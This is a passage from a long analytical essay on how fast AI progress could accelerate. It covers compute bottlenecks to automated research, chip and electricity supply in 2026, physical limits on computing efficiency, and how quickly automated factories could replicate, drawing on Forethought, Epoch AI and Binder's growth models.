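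The timing of automation therefore matters. If AI takes over research soon after a big increase in compute, it could find many new methods without needing more chips, but if training runs have stayed the same size for years, people may already have found the best methods available at that size. The present looks more like the first case because developers have been scaling up quickly, but nobody knows how much there is to find at the newest scales, and past progress is a poor guide to it.

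### Predicting large results from small ones

Both forms of the objection become weaker if researchers can predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run gives a reliable result, the chips that could train one frontier model can run a thousand useful experiments instead. AI would help most if it kept getting better at such predictions, because a one-time improvement would increase the number of useful experiments only once.

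A new method's gain at large scale is easiest to predict when it follows a smooth curve. Researchers can train a few small models of increasing size, see whether the method's lead is growing, and extend the line. The Transformer's lead, for example, grew steadily across small runs. Prediction is much harder when a method does nothing below some threshold, or when its effect reverses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A lab that relied on small experiments would therefore have wrongly chosen to filter at large scale.

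Josephson doubts that very small experiments are enough. He argues that leading companies' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of powerful chips, which is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago. Researchers can probably learn from experiments of this size which methods will do well at the frontier. This explains how progress kept up while frontier-sized experiments became rarer, but it also supports much of Davidson's point. An explosion would start with all the chips a leading company already owns, enough for a very large number of mid-sized experiments. Compute would run short mainly if the experiments had to keep getting bigger.

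Ho's and Davidson's forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho leans towards the view that compute is a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain from software in a year, which is within Davidson's range of 10–40%.

### Experiments that could separate the views

Further study of company accounts is unlikely to settle the matter, because many of the figures are guesses. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers compute budgets of random size and comparing how much each group discovers. They would also test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly varying the amount of labour too, and using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the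 staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the effects of small changes, but probably not of a thousandfold increase in labour, which nobody has experienced.

The most useful experiment would be a version of Trammell's test of larger and larger teams of AI agents, with the compute for experiments held fixed. Each team could try to cut the compute needed to train the same model, with some teams getting a hundred times as much labour as others. According to the formula with equal weights, going from 10 to 1,000 times today's labour would raise output tenfold if *ρ* is 0, nearly fourfold if it is −0.2, and 1.6-fold if it is −0.5. Differences of that size should be detectable even in noisy results.

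Repeating the experiment with a much larger target model would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. If the teams made about as much progress as before on the same compute budget, experiments wouldn't need to grow with the frontier. If they needed a budget that grew in proportion to the target's size, the version with frontier experiments would be closer to the truth. Training large models with the winning methods would then show whether the gains grew, held steady or disappeared at scale.

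Only a few companies could afford the last step, since it may take a full frontier training run. If extra agents added little, it would also be hard to tell whether they had run out of compute, duplicated each other's work, or chosen experiments poorly. Giving some teams more compute as well as more agents would help show whether compute was the limit. The next generation of models might be better at choosing experiments, so researchers would have to repeat the test as AI improved.

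## How quickly chips and electricity could expand

If software progress stops speeding itself up, further acceleration has to come from more compute. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that could supply it, both slower than the software loop. AI could design better chips, or AI and robots could build more of them.

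### Better designs, then more factories

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. In the design loop, AI takes over research at companies like these. The same factories then make faster chips, and the AIs running on those chips design still better ones.

Forethought allows many months for each round, including the time to produce a useful number of the new chips. That time depends on what has changed. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but for an improvement in lithography, ASML has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them before they can use it to make chips.

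Once a better chip is in production, it can quickly make up most of the world's AI compute, because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. If the same factories had then switched to chips ten times as fast, they would have doubled the stock in about two months. No one expects a tenfold improvement in a single step, but the example shows that the slow part is getting a new design into production.

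The production loop has a longer delay because a new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, and automating production of the machines that make ASML's machines would take even longer. But this loop needs no new discoveries. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and twice as many new robots, and if the robots also get better, growth accelerates.

Forethought gives the production loop about an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 65% for the design loop. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. The evidence for the design loop is that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in operations per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment, so extra thinking alone would achieve less.

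Forethought expects the software loop to start first, then chip design, then chip production. AI companies can most easily automate their own research, since they have the data and can watch the work. Chip research is harder to automate because it requires physical experiments and specialised knowledge that experts at other companies pass on to apprentices. Production also needs capable robots, which have been slow to arrive.

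If software stalls early, Forethought's "gradual" scenario seems the most relevant. In that scenario, AI progress begins at about its 2020–2024 pace, held back by the long delays, and speeds up until doubling times fall to months or less. If a large software explosion comes first, much more capable AI might find ways to build factories faster, and the later loops would start quickly. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so. Its only precedent for making computing hardware nearly that fast is that fruit flies, which have brains, can double in number within days, and this is weak evidence about chip factories.

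### Chip supply in late 2026

Compute is already growing quickly without either loop. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, so its doubling time should lengthen from seven months towards nine.

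Buyers would take more computing capacity if they could get it. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Manufacturers have to join each AI processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, and TSMC's main method for this is called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, not processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, processors were scarce too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports shortages in TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes as well as in packaging.

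TSMC plans to increase its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese trade report. Capacity would therefore double in one to two years, which is slower than sales have grown recently. To match that growth, each wafer would have to yield more computing power, or other companies would have to do more of the packaging. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's partners are already expanding.

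Developers can also get more chips by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon has recently secured more of it for its own AI chips. In an emergency, a government or a very rich developer could divert capacity from phones to AI. But the supply of memory and packaging would then limit how many usable AI chips came from that capacity.

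A single supplier can sometimes grow much faster than the industry. For example, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of its shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in one quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It is much harder for all suppliers to grow that fast at once.

### Electricity and the grid

AI chips worldwide needed more than 10 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used projections. In April it estimated that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November it projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments'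 stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The increase would equal the continuous output of nearly 60 one-gigawatt power stations, but doubling the total would take about five years.

A developer who wanted to expand faster than planned would face these typical waits:

| Needed for expansion | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Packaging equipment | Up to 8 months |
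| New chip factory | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |

The figure for packaging equipment comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which relies on unconfirmed industry reports. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

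These waits apply to new orders, so they don't stop projects that already have their equipment and connections. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. But the IEA estimated in 2025 that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned by 2030.

Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating power from gas on site. To make the supply reliable, they need to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. They also have to compete for turbines, orders for which rose by 70% in 2025.

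The projections for electricity are hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. Between 2025 and 2030, compute would rise about 390-fold if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, or nearly 100-fold at You's slower rate. In the April projection, electricity use by AI-focused data centres only triples over the same period, so chips would have to do 30 to 130 times as much computation per joule.

Recent gains in efficiency are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* compares OpenAI's electrical capacity with its computing power, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it). In 2025 the capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and the computing power from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so computing power per watt rose about 1.4-fold. Five years at that rate would raise efficiency about fivefold. If electricity also tripled, computing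 power would grow about 16-fold by 2030, doubling every 15 months.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how people measure AI's electricity use. The IEA says that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that compute tripled, which would have roughly doubled power use even with chips as efficient as OpenAI's. The IEA may be counting too little or Epoch AI too much. The IEA's projection also isn't a physical limit, since the agency thinks demand could be higher after 2030 if suppliers clear the bottlenecks. Still, compute can't keep growing sevenfold or more every two years for long unless electricity use grows much faster than the IEA expects or chips improve much faster than they have.

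### How many AIs one data centre could run

One gigawatt is a large data centre by 2026 standards. The number of AI copies it could run depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Result for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| As many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 | About 900,000 H100-equivalents |
| Each can do 10^15 operations a second, and uses 10% of that when writing text | 9×10^19 useful operations a second |
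| The model uses 100 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight | 450 million tokens a second |
| Each copy writes 50 tokens a second | 9 million copies |

The gigawatt here is the power that reaches the servers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses for its conversion. A data centre would need additional electricity for cooling.

The model's size is the least certain assumption, because the leading companies keep it secret. If the model used a trillion weights per token, the same data centre could run only 900,000 copies. Long tasks also reduce the number. If each copy had to read a 36-gigabyte record of its work for every token, as Mistral Large 2 does with a long text, one H100's memory could support fewer than two copies at 50 tokens a second, and the data centre could run about 1.6 million copies. Newer designs compress that record. A reasonable range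 is one to ten million copies.

Nine million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as about 39 million people with full-time jobs. We can't infer how much useful research they would do from the hours alone, because a million researchers produce less than a million times as much as one.

If better software cut both computation and memory traffic to a tenth, the same data centre could run 90 million copies instead of nine million. Without that saving, a developer would need to build nine more data centres of the same size to run the extra copies. Together, these would need nearly as much power as all the world's AI chips used at the start of 2026.

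Chips can also get better at running AI without doing much more arithmetic, for example by reading memory faster. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that continued, the number of agents the world could run would double about every five and a half months, even if the models didn't improve.

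### The Landauer limit

Since electricity is hard to expand quickly, a great deal depends on how much computation each joule can buy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Its entropy (roughly, the number of arrangements it could be in) falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires releasing heat into them. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9×10^−21 joules per bit.

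Davidson and colleagues use this to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. One joule is enough to erase about 3×10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of 3×10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

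The figure for today's chips is generous. OpenAI's ratio of chips to power implies about 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or perhaps twice as many on 8-bit ones. The figure for the ceiling is also generous, because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. Each multiplication therefore erases far more than 10 bits unless engineers find a way to save the intermediate results.

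Real chips use much more energy than the minimum, partly because they have to be reliable. Heat jostles the electrons in a circuit, and the chance that it flips a bit falls exponentially as the energy holding the bit in place rises. A chip with a hundred billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second has about 10^25 chances a day to make a mistake. To keep the expected number of mistakes near one a day, it needs about 80 times the Landauer energy for each bit. Switching quickly takes still more energy, because a circuit can approach the Landauer limit only if it works very slowly.

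Moving data takes more energy. To send a bit along one millimetre of wire on a chip, a circuit has to charge the wire to about 0.7 volts, which takes around 10^−13 joules, more than 30 million times the Landauer limit. Lower voltages would help, but at room temperature a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at very low voltages it can't switch off properly. Shorter wires would also help, which is one reason manufacturers stack memory close to the processor.

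Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient. Going much further would take a different technology. Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit because it avoids erasing information. But it saves energy only when it runs slowly, and nobody has built a practical large machine of this kind.

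Davidson and colleagues guess in a Forethought essay that effective compute could grow by about 24 factors of ten before reaching physical limits: about 13 from better software, six from better chip technology, and five from building more chips with the energy available on Earth. Using all the Sun's output would add nine more. They call the essay a rough research note, and the software figure is the least certain, with a range of 9 to 17. These limits are so distant that they would hardly slow the early part of a takeoff.

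### The brain as a benchmark

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 operations a second. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it performs about 5×10^13 operations per joule. By this estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as their figure for today's chips and more than 50 times as efficient as the chips in OpenAI's data centres. But nobody knows how many chip operations the brain's activity is equivalent to, and plausible estimates differ by factors of thousands.

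The brain proves that human-level thinking can run on 20 watts, but it doesn't show that engineers can build something similar. The minimum could be even lower, because evolution had to make brains out of living cells and fit them inside a skull, and it couldn't start again with a different material.

An AI copy's energy use is already closer to a brain's than the comparison of operations suggests. At nine million copies per gigawatt, each copy uses about 110 watts, less than six times as much as a brain, although it may not think as well. A copy working with long texts might use 600 watts. A training run of 10^26 operations on OpenAI's chips would take about 75 million kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 5,000 in 30 years. But a company needs to train a model only once, so the training energy is less than 10 kilowatt-hours for each of nine million copies.

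People disagree about how much more energy-efficient than the brain a computer could be. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses about 1.5×10^−14 joules, more than a million times the Landauer limit. He saw this as a sign of how much room there is above human intelligence. In 2022 the engineer Jacob Cannell argued that this comparison is misleading, and that the brain is already close to the practical limit for a computer that erases information as it works. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but a synapse adjusts a signal by a stored strength, much like a multiplication, and a digital circuit would need many reliable bits to do the same. The brain also spends much of its energy sending signals from place to place.

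Cannell's first point is strong. Davidson and colleagues' ceiling of 3×10^19 operations per joule is about 600,000 times the brain's estimated efficiency. If a reliable bit takes 80 times the minimum energy and a multiplication erases 300 bits instead of 10, the ceiling falls to about 250 times the brain's efficiency, before counting any energy for wiring.

His argument about wiring is weaker. He assumes that a signal must use at least the Landauer limit's worth of energy again for every nanometre or so that it travels. At that rate, sending a bit through 10 kilometres of optical fibre would take about 3×10^−8 joules, but commercial equipment does it with less than a hundredth of that. This shows that the energy needed to move a signal depends on engineering and isn't fixed by thermodynamics. It doesn't show how to build a better brain, because optical equipment is far too big to replace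 the wiring between neurons. An efficiency gain of a hundredfold or more over the brain looks physically possible, though the best practical computer would probably fall far short of a millionfold gain.

The dispute matters little for the first few years of a takeoff. Epoch AI thinks a 200-fold gain is possible with the current kind of chip, which would let one gigawatt run nearly two billion copies instead of nine million. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in OpenAI's fleet, that gain would take 16 years. AI designers might find the improvements much faster, but manufacturers would still have to produce each new generation of chips.

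## How fast automated factories could copy themselves

Robots that built chip factories would also have to build more robots and the machines that make robots. A system that copies itself this way needs instructions, a constructor to follow them, materials, energy, and the ability to make nearly all of its own parts.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. His design uses one set of instructions in two ways. The machine follows the instructions to build a new machine, then copies them into it without interpreting them. The instructions therefore don't have to include a description of themselves, which would need to include a description of that description, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an informal version in which the machine operates in a "sea" of spare parts. It reads a tape, finds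 the parts that the tape specifies and joins them together. Once it has built a new machine with a blank tape, it copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's machine assumed a supply of ready-made parts, but a 1980 NASA summer study described a factory that would make its own from lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon, spread into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells, and use about 1.7 megawatts to mine soil, extract the useful elements, and make and assemble parts. Each working year it would produce 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a complete copy.

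According to the study, output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten working years. Each working year takes two calendar years in the study's table, presumably because the Moon's long nights cut off the solar power. The figure assumes that all the factories cooperate on one copy at a time, so that each copy starts work sooner and the total grows 2.7-fold per working year. If each factory instead built its own copy, the total would only double each working year, and output after ten working years would be about 51,000 tonnes a year.

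The hardest requirement is closure, the ability of a system to make everything it consists of. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needed. The rest, known as "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include microelectronics and ball bearings. NASA's team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product if the design used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry.

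Importing the parts a factory can't make itself is cheaper at first. But a factory that makes 95% of its new mass itself (95% closure by mass) and grows by a million tonnes a year would have to import 50,000 tonnes of parts a year. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar factories, calls near-complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication.

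On Earth, industry as a whole already has closure, though no single machine comes close. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, but it can't smelt steel or generate electricity. Together, mines, steel mills, power stations and machine shops can make everything that any of them contains. NASA's team pointed out that an industrialised nation is already a self-replicating system of people and machines. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry to work the same way, with factories replicating as a group and no individual robot able to copy itself. Industry can't manufacture human workers, so robots that could replace them would remove the main limit on its growth. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

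### The maximum growth rate

Suppose an economy makes a single product, which serves both as its equipment and as the material it uses up. It grows fastest if it reinvests all its output. This maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up as inputs, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the equipment needed per unit of annual output.

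Suppose a group of factories has $50 million of equipment and makes $100 million of goods a year, so *k* is half a year's output. Production uses up $50 million of the goods, and another $5 million replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $45 million becomes new equipment, adding 90% to the existing stock. If new equipment starts work as soon as the factories make it, *g* is 0.9 a year and the economy doubles in about nine months.

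Factories could copy themselves much faster by running their equipment for longer hours. Doubling the hours would halve the equipment needed per unit of output. If the equipment also wore out no faster, *g* would rise to 1.9 and the doubling time would fall to less than four and a half months.

A growth estimate has to cover the whole supply chain, because a real economy also needs equipment to make its inputs. Suppose that making $100 million of machinery a year takes $30 million of machinery in the machine factory and $50 million in the steel mill that supplies it. If a tenth of all this wears out each year, $92 million of the output is left for expansion, and the growth rate is 1.15 per year. If the steel mill needed $150 million of machinery instead, and the machine factory stayed the same, the rate would fall to about 0.46.

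### What American industry's accounts imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made such an estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out his method, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarizes it more plainly. His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment each industry has and how quickly it wears out.

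With many industries, the formula becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* is a list of every industry's output. *A*, *D* and *B* are tables of how much of each product each industry needs for inputs, replacements and new equipment, respectively. The solution gives the highest rate at which all industries can grow together, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder assumes that AI can do all the work and otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. Robot bodies at $30,000 each and computing in data centres replace the workers. He then adds other costs one at a time, which gives these doubling times:

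| Assumptions, each added to those above | Round-the-clock shifts with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction takes time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

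A fully automated economy would probably fall between the two columns, so it could double in about a year if it reinvested everything. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

A robot can earn back its price much faster than the economy can double. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. But turning the saved wages into more robots also requires expanding the steel mills, power stations and machine shops, which account for far more of the equipment. In the fastest-growing mix of output, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

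In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and the computing they need lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, assuming round-the-clock shifts and no other added costs. Growth would still be very fast, but the price and efficiency of robots clearly matter. Binder's claim that such a rise wouldn't significantly affect growth therefore looks too strong.

### Delays, consumption and better methods

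Unfinished factories can't help to build more factories, so delays slow growth. If every piece of equipment takes *T* years to start working, the growth rate *g* roughly satisfies

g × e^(gT) = g₀

where *g₀* is the rate without delays. Starting from 0.9 a year, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 9 months to 13, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 21. The effect is smaller than one might expect, because owners don't have to wait for one factory before starting the next. They can have many under construction at once.

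The relevant delay is also shorter than the construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction and the average item waits about half that time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, and one month for equipment. This seems reasonable for ordinary factories, most of which take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

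Consumption slows growth more directly. In the one-product formula, if people consume half of what would otherwise become new equipment, the growth rate halves. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The amount available to people would double at the same rate, so they wouldn't have to choose for long between fast growth and a rising standard of living.

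Keeping 2017 methods probably makes the estimate too low, because companies chose those methods when workers were expensive. An automated factory needs no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It could also use cheaper machinery that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that will be a thousand times larger in ten. Some older methods might also become attractive again. A 1940s steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder finds that American companies' replacement of workers with machinery more than halved the maximum growth rate between 1947 and 2017.

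With changes like these, his central estimate for the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The savings on offices are the most certain part of this. The assumption that industry could combine the cheapest methods from several decades is much less certain, because many products have changed too much to compare.

### Getting there from today's economy

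These doubling times apply only once the economy has shifted to the fastest-growing mix of industries. In that mix, machinery is about 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction is nearly 20%, compared with 5%. Today's economy has many shops, homes and hospitals but relatively few factories that can make machine tools.

Binder modelled the change with a simpler set of 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at today's level or higher. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity output takes about four years to double, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. It doubles again in about two more years. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

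A simple calculation shows why the delay is measured in years but not decades. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's output into an automated sector each year, and that sector grows at rate *g* by reinvesting everything it makes. If it needs equipment worth *c* years of today's output to match the existing economy, it will do so after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

If *g* is 0.6 and *c* is 3, the time is four and a half years when 13% of output is invested, about the share the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. With 0.1% invested, it is twelve and a half years. The automated sector soon provides most of its own investment, so the time less than triples when outside investment is cut by a factor of 130.

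Four years for the first doubling is slow compared with the software gains Davidson and Houlden consider possible, but the later doublings come quickly. If electricity output doubled after four years, again after two more, and then every year, it would reach 64 times today's level within a decade, provided nothing else limited growth.

### Whether chips would hold it back

Semiconductors could be the slowest step, since new chip factories take so long to start operating. When readers of Binder's posts raised this objection, he replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. He argued that such an economy could make up for long lead times by producing more. But he also admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader industry in his tables, and that he hadn't investigated it in detail.

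His reply works better for an economy that has been growing steadily for years, where owners can order chip factories well ahead, than for the transition, when nobody has placed those orders yet. The number of chips required matters a great deal during the transition.

Binder's main assumption is that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. On that basis, a server with eight leading AI chips could control about 30 robots around the clock, and 20 million robots would need between 5 and 6 million chips. The world already had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, so chip supply wouldn't limit the first tens of millions of robots. But the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, 20 million robots would need more than 500 million chips, and chip production would probably limit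 how fast the number of robots could grow.

Better software could ease this shortage by letting the same chips control more robots. This is one way a software explosion could speed up factory replication, even if the explosion came years earlier.

### Robots in late 2026

Companies still make few humanoid robots, but the number is growing rapidly. Fortune (2026) reports that they shipped more than 13,000 in 2025. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) reports over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a different count of 19,100, up from 5,100.

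The Chinese company AgiBot has grown even faster. Liao reports that it had made 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and doubled that total within three months. AgiBot could expand so quickly because other companies already made the motors, batteries and chips, and it needed only a tiny part of what they could supply. Its growth therefore doesn't mean that robots can replicate in three months.

Forecasters expect growth to slow. TechNode reports projections of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies doubling about every 16 months. If shipments instead kept growing 3.7-fold a year, as they did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach about 11 million in 2030. Binder's transition would need robots in numbers of that size, but he assumes that they can do any physical job.

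Today's automated factories can't copy themselves. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that language models can control robot arms and fly drones. He thinks the main obstacle is control, not hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remotely operated machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. An AI that could do every job a person can do over the internet should therefore be able to operate such machines. This is a good argument that robot hardware is nearly adequate, but it doesn't show how soon AI will control it well enough to keep a steel mill running without people.

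Most humanoids don't yet do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and collecting training data, and about 19% to customer service and guidance, which leaves about a fifth for all other uses, including factory work. TechNode classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", but the two figures may not conflict, since robots used for entertainment could count as commercial. Neither figure includes the industrial robots that have worked in car factories for decades. According to Forethought, the world's total number of robots most recently took six years to double.

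### Tasks that resist automation

Robots might learn to do almost every job but still need people for a few. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that the jobs still needing people would be "weak links" that restrain explosive growth. It finds that automation has helped past growth mainly by letting rapidly improving machines take over tasks. As machines take over more tasks, output depends increasingly on the tasks they can't do.

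Binder answers that people freed from automated jobs could do the remaining ones. If one task in twenty still needed people, all of today's workers could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, during which AI could learn the remaining tasks.

This is a good answer if the remaining work is easy to learn. It is less convincing for work such as repairing lithography machines, which few people know how to do. The share of work left to people also matters, because if they still had to do a quarter of the tasks, production could grow only fourfold. But many jobs that might resist automation, such as childcare, contribute little to making machinery, so a shortage of childminders could slow the growth of the whole economy while the number of factories kept doubling.

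### Who would want so much output

In the early years of an economy that doubled every year, most of the output would be machinery sold to other factories. This is a reply to another common objection, that such an economy would soon make more cars and washing machines than people could use. Factory owners would keep buying machinery as long as they expected someone to want the final products.

There is already plenty of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the standard of living of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings. People would also need a way to pay for the extra goods, which isn't guaranteed if robots have taken their jobs. Governments might have to tax the owners of the machines and distribute the money.

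Beyond that point, growth would depend on new kinds of goods or on competition between companies and countries. Suppose two countries start out equal and can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice as much industry after two years. A country that feared its rival might keep building even if its citizens didn't want more products. So weak demand probably wouldn't prevent the first few doublings, but it could slow later ones in a peaceful world where owners had no reason to outgrow each other.

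### Regulation

Governments could also forbid or delay the factories. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines regulation as one of nine counterarguments to explosive growth. Binder expects rules to slow the process but not stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and any place that allowed it would become vastly richer. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base.

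The supply of advanced chips makes early restrictions easier than this suggests. A country that wanted millions of capable robots would need chips from factories that depend on a handful of companies, so a few governments acting together could deny the chips to everyone else for some time. Their control would weaken as other countries learned to make the chips or found ways to use fewer of them.

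Ordinary permits could also cause long delays. The wait for a grid connection, five years or more in many places, is far longer than the construction delays in Binder's estimate. A five-year delay on all equipment would lengthen the one-product economy's doubling time from nine months to about two years and nine months. That is still far faster than large economies grow today, but no new equipment would come online for the first five years. Regulation seems more likely to determine when and where such growth starts than how fast it could eventually get.

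### Why economists expect so little

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. One well-known analysis put the total gain for the American economy at about 1% over ten years. Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. In his view, anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

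Much of the disagreement arises because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, while most economists forecast what AI will do over the next decade, which may not include full automation. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not estimate GDP. If machines became a thousand times as plentiful and their price fell by nearly the same factor, measured GDP might rise far less than the number of machines. The smaller rise in GDP would matter little to an army that wanted drones or a company that wanted to build power stations.

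*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes models in which output rises in proportion to capital alone, although its author still expects AI to cause a step change in the pace of progress. Binder's calculation also has this property, since doubling all the machines doubles everything they make. This is a reasonable assumption for factories as long as the raw materials and energy can double too.

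### From directed workers to much smaller machines

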